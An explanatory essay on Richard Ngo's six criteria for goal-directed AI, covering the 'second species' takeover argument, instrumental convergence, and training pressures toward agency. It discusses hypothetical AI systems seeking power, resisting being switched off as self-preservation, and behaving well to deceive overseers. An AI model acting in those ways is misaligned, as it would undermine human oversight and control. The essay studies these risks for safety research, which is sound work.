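# Richard Ngo's six criteria for goal-directed AI

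## The report and the question of what it means for an AI to have goals

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) is a report of about 15,000 words on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might threaten humanity. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people or better. In one section, Ngo considers what it would take for such a system to have goals of its own and proposes six criteria, each a matter of degree.

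Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI when Daniel Filan interviewed him about the report in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He wrote it because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments about AGI. He thought the early ones were less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent ones were scattered and brief. He meant only to summarise what other people had said, but as the text grew it came to represent his own views more than anyone else's. He first shared it as a Google Doc, and later posted much of the discussion from its comments as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*.

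### The second species argument

At the centre of the report is what Ngo calls the "second species" argument. People control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control, and do not want to obey, then humanity might end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo breaks this into four premises. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argues, there is a significant chance that:

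1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want and trade off against what people do want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo's six criteria are meant to support premise 2. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranks the four premises by how confident he is in each, conditional on the ones before it, and puts premise 2 last.

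Being better at something does not by itself bring power, so this step of the second species argument needs work. In 2024, Joe Carlsmith called the argument the most succinct case for AI risk, but also very far from airtight. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues such arguments, lists the objection that a calculator already outdoes every human at sums without dominating anybody. Ngo similarly writes that intelligence alone did not lead to human success, which also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". The argument therefore needs an account of what would play the part of that drive in a machine. Ngo admits that his own account may rely too heavily on the human case, but adds that nobody has a clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

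### How an AI could come to hold power

Ngo uses "power" to mean the ability to decide how the world goes without deferring back to humans. He distinguishes three ways an AI could get it. The AI might pursue power as a means to some other goal, pursue it for its own sake, as some people do, or gain it without seeking it, for instance because people handed it over. He calls an AI "influence-seeking", a term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, if it pursues power as either a means or an end. The report is about dangers from what AIs do intentionally, so it largely leaves out power that an AI gains without seeking it. Ngo considers the pursuit of power as an end in itself important and underexplored, but most of the debate, and most of his own discussion, concerns power as a means.

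The usual reason to expect AIs to want power as a means is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that some subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. These subgoals include self-preservation, acquiring resources, developing technology and self-improvement. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to prove theorems would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish the job if somebody switched it off.

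Ngo accepts the thesis but does not think it is enough to show that AGIs would be dangerous. He argues that an agent's final goals must also be large enough in scale that more power would help achieve them, and that the agent must identify the useful subgoals and keep pursuing them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this combination "goal-directed agency" and did not think it was yet clear whether AGIs would have it.

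Human experience makes it seem obvious that AIs with goals will seek power as a means to achieve them, but Ngo thinks this evidence is less clear than it looks. People do earn and save money without knowing what they will spend it on, and can easily imagine being much better at it if they were cleverer. But evolution also gave people short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself. Humanity could conquer the world without anyone strategising over centuries, because many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield. So throughout history people may have wanted power for its own sake as much as for other ends, and it is hard to say in what proportion.

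A reader of the report challenged Ngo with a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, turns everything around it into computing hardware. The reader suggested that this shows even a modest goal gives a system reason to seek power. Ngo replied that the story skips the most important part, which is what it means to "give an AI a goal". If trainers reward a system every time it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it might learn the goal of solving maths problems by any means possible. It might equally learn the goal of solving them by thinking about them, which is not large-scale in his sense. He compared this to wanting to put a cup on a table. If doing so somehow required world peace, he would forget about the cup rather than take up world peace as a subgoal.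 He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad word, since it describes how the agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself.

A superintelligent AI could turn out to be less focused on large-scale goals than people are. Ngo mentions a few ways this might happen. The AI's final goals might be small in scale. They might be deontological, meaning that they consist of rules to follow (such as never deceiving anyone) rather than results to bring about. Or people might build what he calls "tool AIs", which follow instructions very well but have no goals of their own. To judge which of these is possible, let alone likely, we first need to know what it means to have a goal.

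### Being good at something without aiming at it

Ngo first distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A system's design objectives are what it was built or selected to do well, while an agent's goals are what the agent itself is trying to achieve. Insects, for example, contribute to complex hierarchical societies only because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they don't need to understand those societies to do so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In 2020 Ngo said the phrase described image classifiers, and probably also AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two systems that had learned to play complex video games through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward.

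The gap between an AI's design objective and its own goals also explains how it could gain power without aiming at it. A system might trade stocks very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Even if its makers built it to accumulate power, so that power was its design objective, the system itself would not be seeking power. This makes it harder to predict an AI's behaviour from its training, because the reward reflects the design objective, and the agent's goals have to be worked out separately.

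### Three definitions that Ngo found wanting

What is it, then, for a system to have a goal of its own? The most mathematical answer available comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A utility function U assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

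Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that it can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The other two, continuity and independence, concern how it treats gambles.

Some people have used the theorem to predict that any sufficiently capable AI will be an expected utility maximiser, since an agent that breaks the axioms seems to harm itself. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo 2019) discusses the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller ends up back at the start, $150 poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was early to argue that AGI could be an existential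 risk and later debated Ngo at length, had argued that strong optimisation should remove such foolishness.

But the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the entire history of the world, the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip, and paying for one is not foolish. The same reasoning works for any behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. If U is 1 for the one history in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 for every other history, then the robot maximises U perfectly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, since each maximises the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. Ngo objects to the framework because practically any behaviour fits it,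 so it does not narrow down what to expect from a powerful AGI.

One might try to rescue the theorem by letting utility attach only to snapshots of the world at a single moment. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* Ngo gives two reasons why this does not help much. It rules out perfectly sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because no single snapshot need contain enough information to show whether the author succeeded. And the traveller never really gets back to the same state: they are older, possibly sunburnt, and remember the trip. Unless someone decides which differences matter, no series of choices can ever count as inconsistent. (Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in the essay's formal definitions, though he stood by its broad thrust.)

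*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts all of this but maintains that if it is a *good idea* to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is doing the modelling. That seems right. The robot's utility function is useless for prediction because one has to know every twitch before writing it down. But the argument then depends on when such a model is useful, which the axioms don't determine. By 2022 Ngo read Yudkowsky more sympathetically on this point. He told Filan that utility functions were best seen as a pointer towards some later, more precise theory of agency, which nobody yet had.

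Dennett proposes the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. This works well for a chess program because people already know the program is supposed to win. Ngo objects that the method needs such knowledge in advance, and that predicting a neural network with a trillion parameters is very different from predicting a familiar artefact. Relying on what people know about human goals would beg the question, because a theory of agency should settle how far that knowledge applies to AIs.

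One commenter thought this too harsh, arguing that goals have a special structure (they are compressed, for example), so there are not that many of them and the stance does narrow the possibilities. That may be right, but a goal that is simple in a network's own concepts need not look simple to a person. Ngo did keep one idea from Dennett, that calling something an agent is a choice about how to model it and only makes sense at certain levels of abstraction.

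The remaining definition comes from a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimisation. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser produced by training. Ngo called this a promising start but found it unclear what explicit representation means, and asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it represents nothing explicitly, the definition excludes people, the clearest example of optimisers.

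Ngo also complained that the definition does not separate a human planner from gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps, each in whichever direction reduces the error a little. This is a local search, limited to the next step, whereas a person planning a journey can compare whole routes before setting out. In his interview with Filan, Ngo said that the idea of mesa-optimisers was incredibly important when it first came out, but that he had been moving a little away from the term. He expected real systems to fall somewhere between one guided purely by its reward function and one that makes no reference to it.

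### Why Ngo looks inside the system

Despite his complaints, Ngo agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that the definition should refer to what goes on inside the system. He calls such definitions "cognitive". Expected utility and the intentional stance are "behavioural" definitions, which treat the system as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. According to Ngo, they therefore cannot account for bounded rationality, where a system tries to achieve a goal but does not take the best actions for achieving it. If a beginner loses forty games of chess in a row, the goal that best fits the moves alone might well be to lose. To see that the beginner was trying to win, an observer needs to know something about how they chose their moves, which positions they were hoping for and what they overlooked.

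The six criteria are abilities that a goal-directed system uses when it thinks, from self-awareness to flexibility in its plans. Ngo prefers this kind of cognitive definition to a behavioural one, and not only because behaviour can mislead. When discussing how to define intelligence, which raises the same choice, he wrote that a cognitive definition would be much more valuable for thinking about AGI than a behavioural one, even if the two ranked all possible agents identically.

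It is also harder to apply. A network's behavior is easy to observe, but checking whether it plans, or how it weighs outcomes, requires examining its internal workings. Ngo told Filan in 2022 that he was fairly pessimistic that this kind of research would keep up with the growth of the most sophisticated models.

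## The six criteria and the objections to them

Ngo's list describes what a goal-directed system does when it decides how to act:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Ngo calls these sequences "plans".
3. Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by considering the value of the outcomes each would produce.
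4. Scale: its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified towards carrying out the single plan it judges best.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, instead of repeating the same patterns of behaviour.

Each trait is a spectrum, and a system can be high on one and low on another, so there are many ways to be less than fully agentic. Ngo offers the list as a good starting point and does not claim that it is precise or complete. He gives no rule for combining the traits. When a commenter pressed him on individual items, he said that a system should count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them. This leaves open how to compare a system that plans far ahead but pursues its goals inconsistently with one that pursues a single goal consistently but plans only a few hours ahead.

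### Self-awareness, planning and consequentialism

Ngo thinks an AGI might lack a first-person point of view, though people find it hard to imagine intelligence without one. If it learned only from abstract, third-person data, it could build a very sophisticated model of the world that doesn't include itself or its outputs. He suggests that a sufficiently advanced language model or physics model might be like this. It could work out how a dam would fail without representing that somebody will read its answer and act on it.

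Self-awareness is the most unusual of the six criteria. Adam Shimi and co-authors compared definitions of goal-directedness across the literature and found no other that required it. But it matters to the argument about power, because a system that doesn't know it exists has no reason to stop anyone from switching it off. One reader of Ngo's report doubted that a system that learns by running experiments would stay without self-awareness. Such a system would keep encountering the effects of its own outputs, and would do better if it modelled them.

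Ngo expects highly intelligent systems to be able to plan by default, but they may not always do so. Training might confine a system to certain types of plan. A question-answering system, for example, might only consider plans that solve one subproblem and then the next. The commenter who had defended Dennett's intentional stance objected that a system with such limits could still be goal-directed, and that the limits would mainly make deceptive plans harder to pull off. Ngo agreed that these limits guarantee nothing and called them one contributing factor. He added that people often restrict themselves to things they have seen others do, which makes them less goal-directed.

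In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that an action is right or wrong only because of its consequences. Ngo's sense is more general: an agent is consequentialist if its preferences among actions depend mainly on what the actions lead to, whatever it thinks about morality. He says people fall short of this because they often obey rules against certain actions or kinds of reasoning. A commenter thought this understated how far people fall short, since they also act from habit, from instinct, in imitation of others or because the activity itself feels good. Another reader thought it overstated the gap, since an agent may learn a rule because following it works better than calculating consequences, and then obeying the rule is hardly a departure from consequentialism. That seems right about some rules, but it makes the trait harder to detect, because someone who keeps promises for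 the benefits and someone who keeps them on principle will behave alike until keeping a promise stops being beneficial.

The commenter who raised the point about limited plans also argued that these three traits together amount to an optimiser, meaning something that searches through plans and ranks them against an objective. Ngo had criticised Hubinger and colleagues for requiring an explicitly represented objective, but a system that ranks outcomes needs something to rank them by. Ngo replied that his definition relies more on the system representing the values of its choices, and admitted he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

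The difference between Ngo's version and the one with an explicit objective is probably small. A chess player may feel that one move is better than another without having any formula for what makes a position good. Ngo's version clearly includes that player, while the explicit version might not, but Ngo's version does not explain where the feeling comes from. The commenter preferred the explicit version because it is obviously weird and so clearly needs clarification, whereas the same problem is harder to see in Ngo's criteria.

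### Scale

Ngo considers scale a crucial trait for AIs that act in the real world, because an agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. The same commenter asked whether a choice being "sensitive" to distant effects means that the agent prefers long-term plans, doesn't discount the future, or cares equally about things near and far.

Ngo meant something much weaker, that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes must sometimes lead to different current choices. A hypothetical system could meet this condition even if it halved the weight of an effect for every year of delay. An effect thirty years away would count for about a billionth of the same effect today, but it would still settle the choice between two plans that were otherwise equal. Nobody would call that system a long-term schemer. As the commenter pointed out in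 reply, the degree to which a system weighs such outcomes therefore matters a great deal.

The exchange about the Riemann hypothesis raised a further complication. Ngo had said that if putting a cup on a table somehow required world peace, he would forget about the cup. He attributed this to how thinking works rather than to having safe values. In his view, a goal comes with a lot of unspoken context (which cup, which table, what sorts of action), and people notice when that context has changed dramatically. A large-scale goal is one with a mental "ignore context" tag attached. Some people have goals like that, but two agents could have what sounds like exactly the same goal when only one of them has the tag.

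The reader who had raised the Riemann case suspected that this assumed too much, because an AI would need common sense to know when to drop a goal, and an AI with that kind of common sense might already have to be aligned. Ngo answered that it may be very hard to train an AI without common sense, since common sense is useful in general and minds might not extrapolate to crazy edge cases by default. For example, an AI rewarded for obeying instructions will only do well if it understands what people mean. The reader also wondered whether Ngo was describing an override, as when somebody dying of thirst stops caring about cake. Ngo said he was not, and that the goal itself is only defined in a small setting because the agent does not think in ways that extend it further.

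He gave the example of someone who wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by a percentage point by ordering ten. They might decline because they want to save money. But even if they don't care about money, they may be thinking "get a coffee" and not "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability".

Some illustrative numbers help here. Suppose each order arrives 95% of the time, independently of the others. With two orders, the chance that at least one arrives is:

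1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, or 99.75%

A tenth coffee order raises the probability of getting coffee by only about one in 540 billion. An agent that maximised that probability, and saw no downside to ordering, would still place that order and as many more as it could. Somebody who just wants a coffee would stop at one order. Ngo says some people treat all their goals this way, and asks why an AI couldn't too. He was pretty uncertain whether training would produce bounded or unbounded goals by default, though he thought bounded goals more natural for tasks like managing a specific factory.

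Another commenter accepted the distinction but thought Ngo had misclassified it. If one system tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis by thinking, and another first converts the galaxy into a supercomputer, the commenter argued, both may have the same goal, and the second has more agency, partly because it considers more varied and sophisticated plans. This objection has some force, since the planning criterion already covers how wide a range of plans a system considers. But it doesn't account for the cup example, in which Ngo considers achieving world peace and is indifferent to it.

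### Coherence and flexibility

People lack coherence when they are torn, for example between a quick intuition and slower deliberation, or when their goals change a lot over time. Ngo says this may be an accident of human evolution, but he doesn't rule out that a single AGI could develop separate modules with similar problems. The commenter agreed that an agent with an unchanging goal would be very dangerous, but doubted that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. Ngo replied that it needn't, but that it must keep the goal for more than a few minutes and the whole system must be working towards it.

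An agent might turn out inflexible if it develops in an environment where one initial plan is usually enough, or where planning gets in the way of acting. Ngo says such an agent might be "sphexish", after *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. In the usual telling, the wasp leaves its prey at the mouth of the burrow while it checks inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it repeats this each time the prey is moved. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits, which are automatic and rigid, from goal-directed behaviour, which takes more thought but adjusts when the situation changes.

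### Ngo's test cases

Ngo applies the criteria to several kinds of system but does not score each one on all six. In the table, entries in italics are inferences from his definitions, and the rest are his.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
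| GPS navigator | *None* | *Slight* | Limited | *Slight* | *Slight* | *Slight* |
| Most animals | Varies | *Low* | Varies | *Low* | Varies | *Varies* |
| Question-answering system | *May be absent* | May be absent | May be absent | *May be absent* | *Unclear* | *Unclear* |
| AGI as traditionally conceived | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |

The navigator counts as slightly consequentialist because it reroutes people based on traffic congestion. Ngo says only that it perhaps has some of the other traits to a slight degree. It compares many possible routes, but it plans nothing except routes, and someone else does the driving.

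Ngo claims that an agent lacking either planning or consequentialism could serve as a question-answering system. One reader was less sure, because a good answer to a question about long-term action may require planning on the questioner's behalf. This objection seems sound for planning but weaker for consequentialism, because a system can work out what would follow from each of someone else's options without preferring any of the results.

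Whether an AI will seek power depends on the content of its goals as well as on how it scores on the six criteria. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI with the goal of remaining subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence. The same reader found this too hopeful, since such an AI might seek influence to create a world in which it could be certain of staying subordinate. An AI that wants power for its own sake could also pursue it while lacking many of the traits.

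### Groups of agents, and agents as groups

The six definitions don't require a single neural network to have all the traits. Ngo thinks they can also apply to a collective, and that coherence is easiest to understand there, since members can have more or less similar goals and coordinate more or less well. One of many AIs contributing to a plan may also have limited flexibility, in that it can carry out the plan but not rethink it very well. Some systems already divide planning and execution between different AI agents.

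How agentic a group of AIs is depends partly on the experience its members have had with one another. If training mostly rewards them for cooperating, the group may be goal-directed even though no member is. Ngo also expects some competition, which would make the group less coherent and could teach each member to take influence from the others. Members that never met in training would have to coordinate using skills they had learned for other things. They might be able to do this in ways people can't, such as by sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect.

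Specialisation within a collective also matters. Copies of one agent would probably understand each other well and largely share goals, so studying the original might be enough to predict how the group will behave. A collective of different specialists could be much more agentic than any one of them, in which case it might be safer to deploy only some of them at a time.

In 2025, after leaving OpenAI for independent research, Ngo took this further and proposed that individual agents are themselves coalitions of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made of smaller subagents. He wants a theory that works at every level, from the parts of a person's mind up to companies and countries.

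His argument starts from a problem with expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, and merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If there are N cakes, Alice gets a of them and her weight is w, the merged agent maximises:

w × a + (1 − w) × (N − a) = (1 − w) × N + (2w − 1) × a

The weighted average is largest when Alice gets every cake if w is above one half, and when Bob gets every cake if w is below one half. At exactly one half the agent is indifferent, and the smallest bribe could sway it. An agent that maximizes this average cannot value fairness between the two. Ngo suggests that subagents should instead agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice.

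Some commenters defended the standard theory. They argued that if Alice really values cake in direct proportion to its amount, she should happily accept a gamble that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and nothing otherwise. One of them also argued that any merger that captures all the available gains produces an expected utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Ngo answered that this works only under idealised bargaining. In practice, each party has reason to lie about its situation beforehand, and the loser of the toss has reason to back out.

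In 2020 Ngo treated internal conflict as falling short of full agency. In the later theory every agent has some internal conflict, and coherence depends on how its parts settle their disputes. Some unity is still necessary, because a complex plan needs control over many parts of the agent at once, and Ngo suggests that subagents might bid for that control in an auction. But he concedes that a procedure for settling disputes may have no beliefs or goals of its own, even if all the subagents do. He called these ideas vague and tentative, and they are more a reason to distrust a simple score on the fifth criterion than a replacement for it.

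### Carlsmith's shorter definition

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, considers his own analysis most similar to Ngo's among the existing ones, but asks for less. He has two conditions that concern agency. "Agentic planning" means that a system makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. (A third condition, "advanced capability", concerns how good the system is at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion.)

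Agentic planning roughly combines Ngo's planning and consequentialism. Strategic awareness overlaps with his self-awareness criterion but is more specific, since a system could know that it is part of the world without understanding how power would help it. Ngo's other three criteria, scale, coherence and flexibility, do not appear as separate requirements.

The biggest difference is over scale. An AI that understands power very well but only wants to finish today's proof can satisfy Carlsmith's definition. He leaves the question of whether it would be dangerous to later steps of his argument, where he asks whether such systems would seek power in unintended ways and whether this would have a high impact, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. For Ngo, that question is partly about whether the AI is highly goal-directed in the first place. Carlsmith's approach makes it easier to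 assign a probability to each step, but Ngo's does more to explain why a capable planner might not seek power.

### Measuring the traits

None of these definitions includes a test. The most developed attempts to create one mostly start from behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations of how something moves through a toy environment. One treated it as a device, which maps its history to its next action, and the other as an agent that learns and pursues a reward. Their method initially favours simpler explanations, then calculates how probable each one is given the observed movements. It classified running in circles as device-like and going straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

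MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, one imagines agents that pursue it more or less reliably and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does. For a single decision among n options:

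score = average of log₂ P(choice made | best-fitting agent) − log₂(1/n)

For example, a system that repeatedly faces the same two options scores 1 bit if it always takes the one with the higher utility, about 0.19 bits if it does so three quarters of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. MacDermott and colleagues can also apply the measure without knowing the utility function, by considering a class of possible functions or by specifying only which variables the utility depends on.

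Among Ngo's traits, this measure bears most directly on consequentialism. It might also capture scale if the chosen variables were far away or far in the future. It provides little evidence about the other four, because a system could score well by reflex, without a plan or any notion of itself. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses two kinds of simple computing machine to illustrate the general problem. In the first kind, the current state and input determine a single next step, while in the second they may allow several. A machine of the first kind can emulate one of the second, so its behaviour can fit a description that its mechanism does not.

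Ngo gives three reasons for not relying on observed behaviour. When he wrote, there were no AGIs to observe, so anyone asking whether they would be goal-directed had to consider how the trait might arise. A system might also behave well to deceive the people watching it. And anyone who built a dangerously goal-directed system would need to know what in its training had made it that way in order to avoid building another.

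Studying a system's internals also has difficulties, and some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property at all. A behavioural score depends on how the method defines "goal" and "agent", while a study of a network's internals depends on what the researcher takes the internal states to mean. Both approaches also assume that someone can list the possible goals. On this view, a high score shows only that a particular model of agency fits the system well. Ngo can accept much of this, because he already takes from Dennett the idea that calling something an agent is a choice about how to model it. But the objection weakens the case for preferring cognitive definitions, since a researcher who finds numbers in a network that seem to rank outcomes must still decide whether to interpret them that way.

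## Whether training produces agents that meet the criteria

Ngo also considered what kind of training would give a system all six traits. He thought that agency would not appear in an AI unless training selected for it, but also that several pressures would push people towards training that does. The argument has four steps:

1. Agency is a set of capabilities that an AI has to develop during training, and they will not arise without selection for them.
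2. Open-ended environments select for them, especially when tasks run for a long time or the AI has competitors.
3. Agentic systems are more useful, so economic demand will push developers towards this sort of training.
4. An AI that learns its goals on small tasks may generalise them to much larger scales.

Step 1 on its own is good news, since it means people could build very intelligent AIs that are not agents, but the other three steps explain why they might build agents instead.

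### Intelligence without agency

A commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* connected step 1 to the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that the classic arguments for AI risk show that most possible agents with large-scale goals would do terrible things, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Ngo liked the connection, though he said he had mostly been looking for a way to describe highly agentic systems that lack large-scale goals.

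Ngo did not try to settle this question by predicting how engineers would design an AGI. Some reinforcement learners are model-based, so they learn to predict what their actions will lead to and plan with those predictions. Others are model-free and learn directly which actions tend to earn reward. Ngo expected that a model-free AGI would end up planning with an implicit model anyway, and that a model-based AGI would have a model so abstract that people could infer little from its architecture about how it thinks.

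Ngo grants that a system that is already very intelligent can acquire the six traits more easily. But the language models of 2020 could answer a wide range of questions, and he could imagine them improving until they answered questions no human can, while still having none of the traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful cognition without itself being very goal-directed.

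The comparison with vision shows that difficult cognition can happen without goals. It is less clear that research is like vision, because a researcher has to decide what to look at next and when to give up on an approach. Developers have since trained their leading models to act as well as answer questions, so Ngo's scenario remains untested.

His other evidence for step 1 is Moravec's paradox, which is that skills people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for AIs, while skills any toddler has, such as crossing a cluttered room, are often hard for them. The usual explanation is that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it. Goals and desires are also ancient, so Ngo suggests that an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one that wants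 things. Understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to people because their ancestors survived by acting. Even a reinforcement learner might not develop all the traits if its training consists mostly of answering questions.

I would put less weight on the paradox for systems that learn from human text.

A language model does not have to develop goals from nothing, because it learns to predict text written by people who had goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) cite evidence from Jacob Andreas that language models represent the goals of human writers and use them to imitate those writers. Imitating a goal is different from having one, but some of the capabilities a goal-directed agent needs may already be present before anyone selects for agency.

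Under Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services, as summarized in *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction.

### Pressures towards agency

Ngo thinks people developed general intelligence because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended environment. The closest equivalent for an AI would be reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world, or perhaps in very long conversations. Agents that consider the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better there, so training will strengthen whatever makes them do so. Suppose agents earn reward for the food they collect. An agent that plants crops will fall behind one that picks berries at first, then overtake it after the harvest. Training will favor planting only if some runs last past the harvest.

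Competition should add to this pressure, since an agent has to adapt its plans when rivals interfere and benefits from looking further ahead than they do. But Ngo thinks the overall effect of many interacting agents is very hard to predict. In humans, such interaction led to altruism, some of which is not consequentialist, as when people help strangers without working out what will result.

In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo criticised proposals for "myopic" AIs, which would care only about the near future. He argued that if a system is highly competent, something must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods, and he had seen no explanation of how that could happen without the system coming to pursue long-term goals. But he also gave a reason not to assume that selection produces the most extreme motivations it could reward. Dog breeding rewards dogs, in some abstract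 sense, for taking over the world, but it has not pushed their motivations in that direction. Step 2 therefore looks much stronger as a prediction of competent planners than of agents with all six traits at full strength.

Step 3 concerns which training methods developers will choose if several work. The broader an AI's task, the more valuable it is for the AI to find ways of doing it that it wasn't specifically trained to use. Ngo gives the example of an AI that answers questions. He suggests that people might get far more out of it if it aimed to improve their understanding of the world than if it only answered accurately, because it could then notice that a user has asked the wrong question.

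Ngo adds the condition that alignment problems do not become serious until AGI is close. If they became serious earlier, customers might prefer less agentic systems. He thought most safety researchers would rather build less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align the more agentic ones. Some had also worked on making AIs less agentic directly, for instance through quantilisation, where a system picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. Ngo says that unclear concepts of agency had held this work back.

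An AI that can modify itself might also make itself more agentic, since this would help it achieve its goals. People do the same when they try to stop procrastinating. Ngo credits the idea to Anna Salamon. Self-modification of this kind can only increase agency that already exists, because a system with no goals has no reason to attempt it.

AIs now help build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is strong evidence that AIs can improve AIs, but not that any of them does so to serve its own goals.

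### How small goals might become large ones

Ngo does not expect training tasks to match the scale or duration of everything people want AIs to do, so training would not directly select for very large-scale goals. He thinks AIs' goals are likely to generalise to larger scales anyway, because human goals did. Some people try to influence the whole world, or the world centuries from now, although evolution never significantly favoured caring about either. Developers will also want some of this generalisation, because an AI running a company would need to choose actions based on their effects over years or decades.

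To explain how training might produce agents that meet the criteria, Ngo describes goals in terms of the agent's concepts. These concepts may refer to outcomes, rules, or the agent's own thinking. For example, someone who wants to be "cooperative" is often thinking about how to act as well as about results. If the concepts generalize to new circumstances, the goals do too.

This could happen when an agent moves from simulation to reality and transfers its attitudes to the real counterparts of simulated things. Ngo asks readers to imagine discovering that they have lived in a simulation and stepping out into a similar but real world, where they would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships. It could also result from how the goal is framed. An agent that always earned reward for accumulating resources might learn the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible", which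 has no limit. Or agents that compete in a small contest might learn the goal of outcompeting one another, and keep it when they operate at a very large scale.

Predicting any of this requires knowing which concepts an agent will have and how it will reason about them, which Ngo admits looks intractable. He guessed, citing Moravec's paradox, that AI goals would resemble high-level human thought more than low-level human thought. A commenter pointed out that this is in tension with his objection to Dennett's intentional stance, that people cannot assume AIs have familiar goals. Ngo had already said he was still pretty confused about the question.

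The human precedent shows that goals can grow in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect it, because most people never try to steer the next thousand years. Ngo's argument to Filan about abstraction is stronger. Intelligence is closely linked to seeing the higher-level pattern in a situation, and developers want AIs to do this nearly everywhere, so keeping an AI's goals small would mean making an exception for goals alone. That exception may not be hard to make, since Ngo's example of the cup and world peace suggests that people make it all the time.

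### The 2022 training story

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* specifies a training method, which the earlier report did not. A large network first learns to predict data such as text. Developers then fine-tune it on many computer-based tasks by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the network's outputs, developers train a reward function on those judgements, and further training strengthens the behaviour that the function scores highly.

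Ngo and colleagues expect such a system to develop "situational awareness", the ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing what to do. A model that follows requests does better if it knows what people usually want from AIs and what it can and can't do. This ability is close to the self-awareness criterion. In a later version of the paper, they report an early sign of it, with GPT-4 correctly answering 85% of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training.

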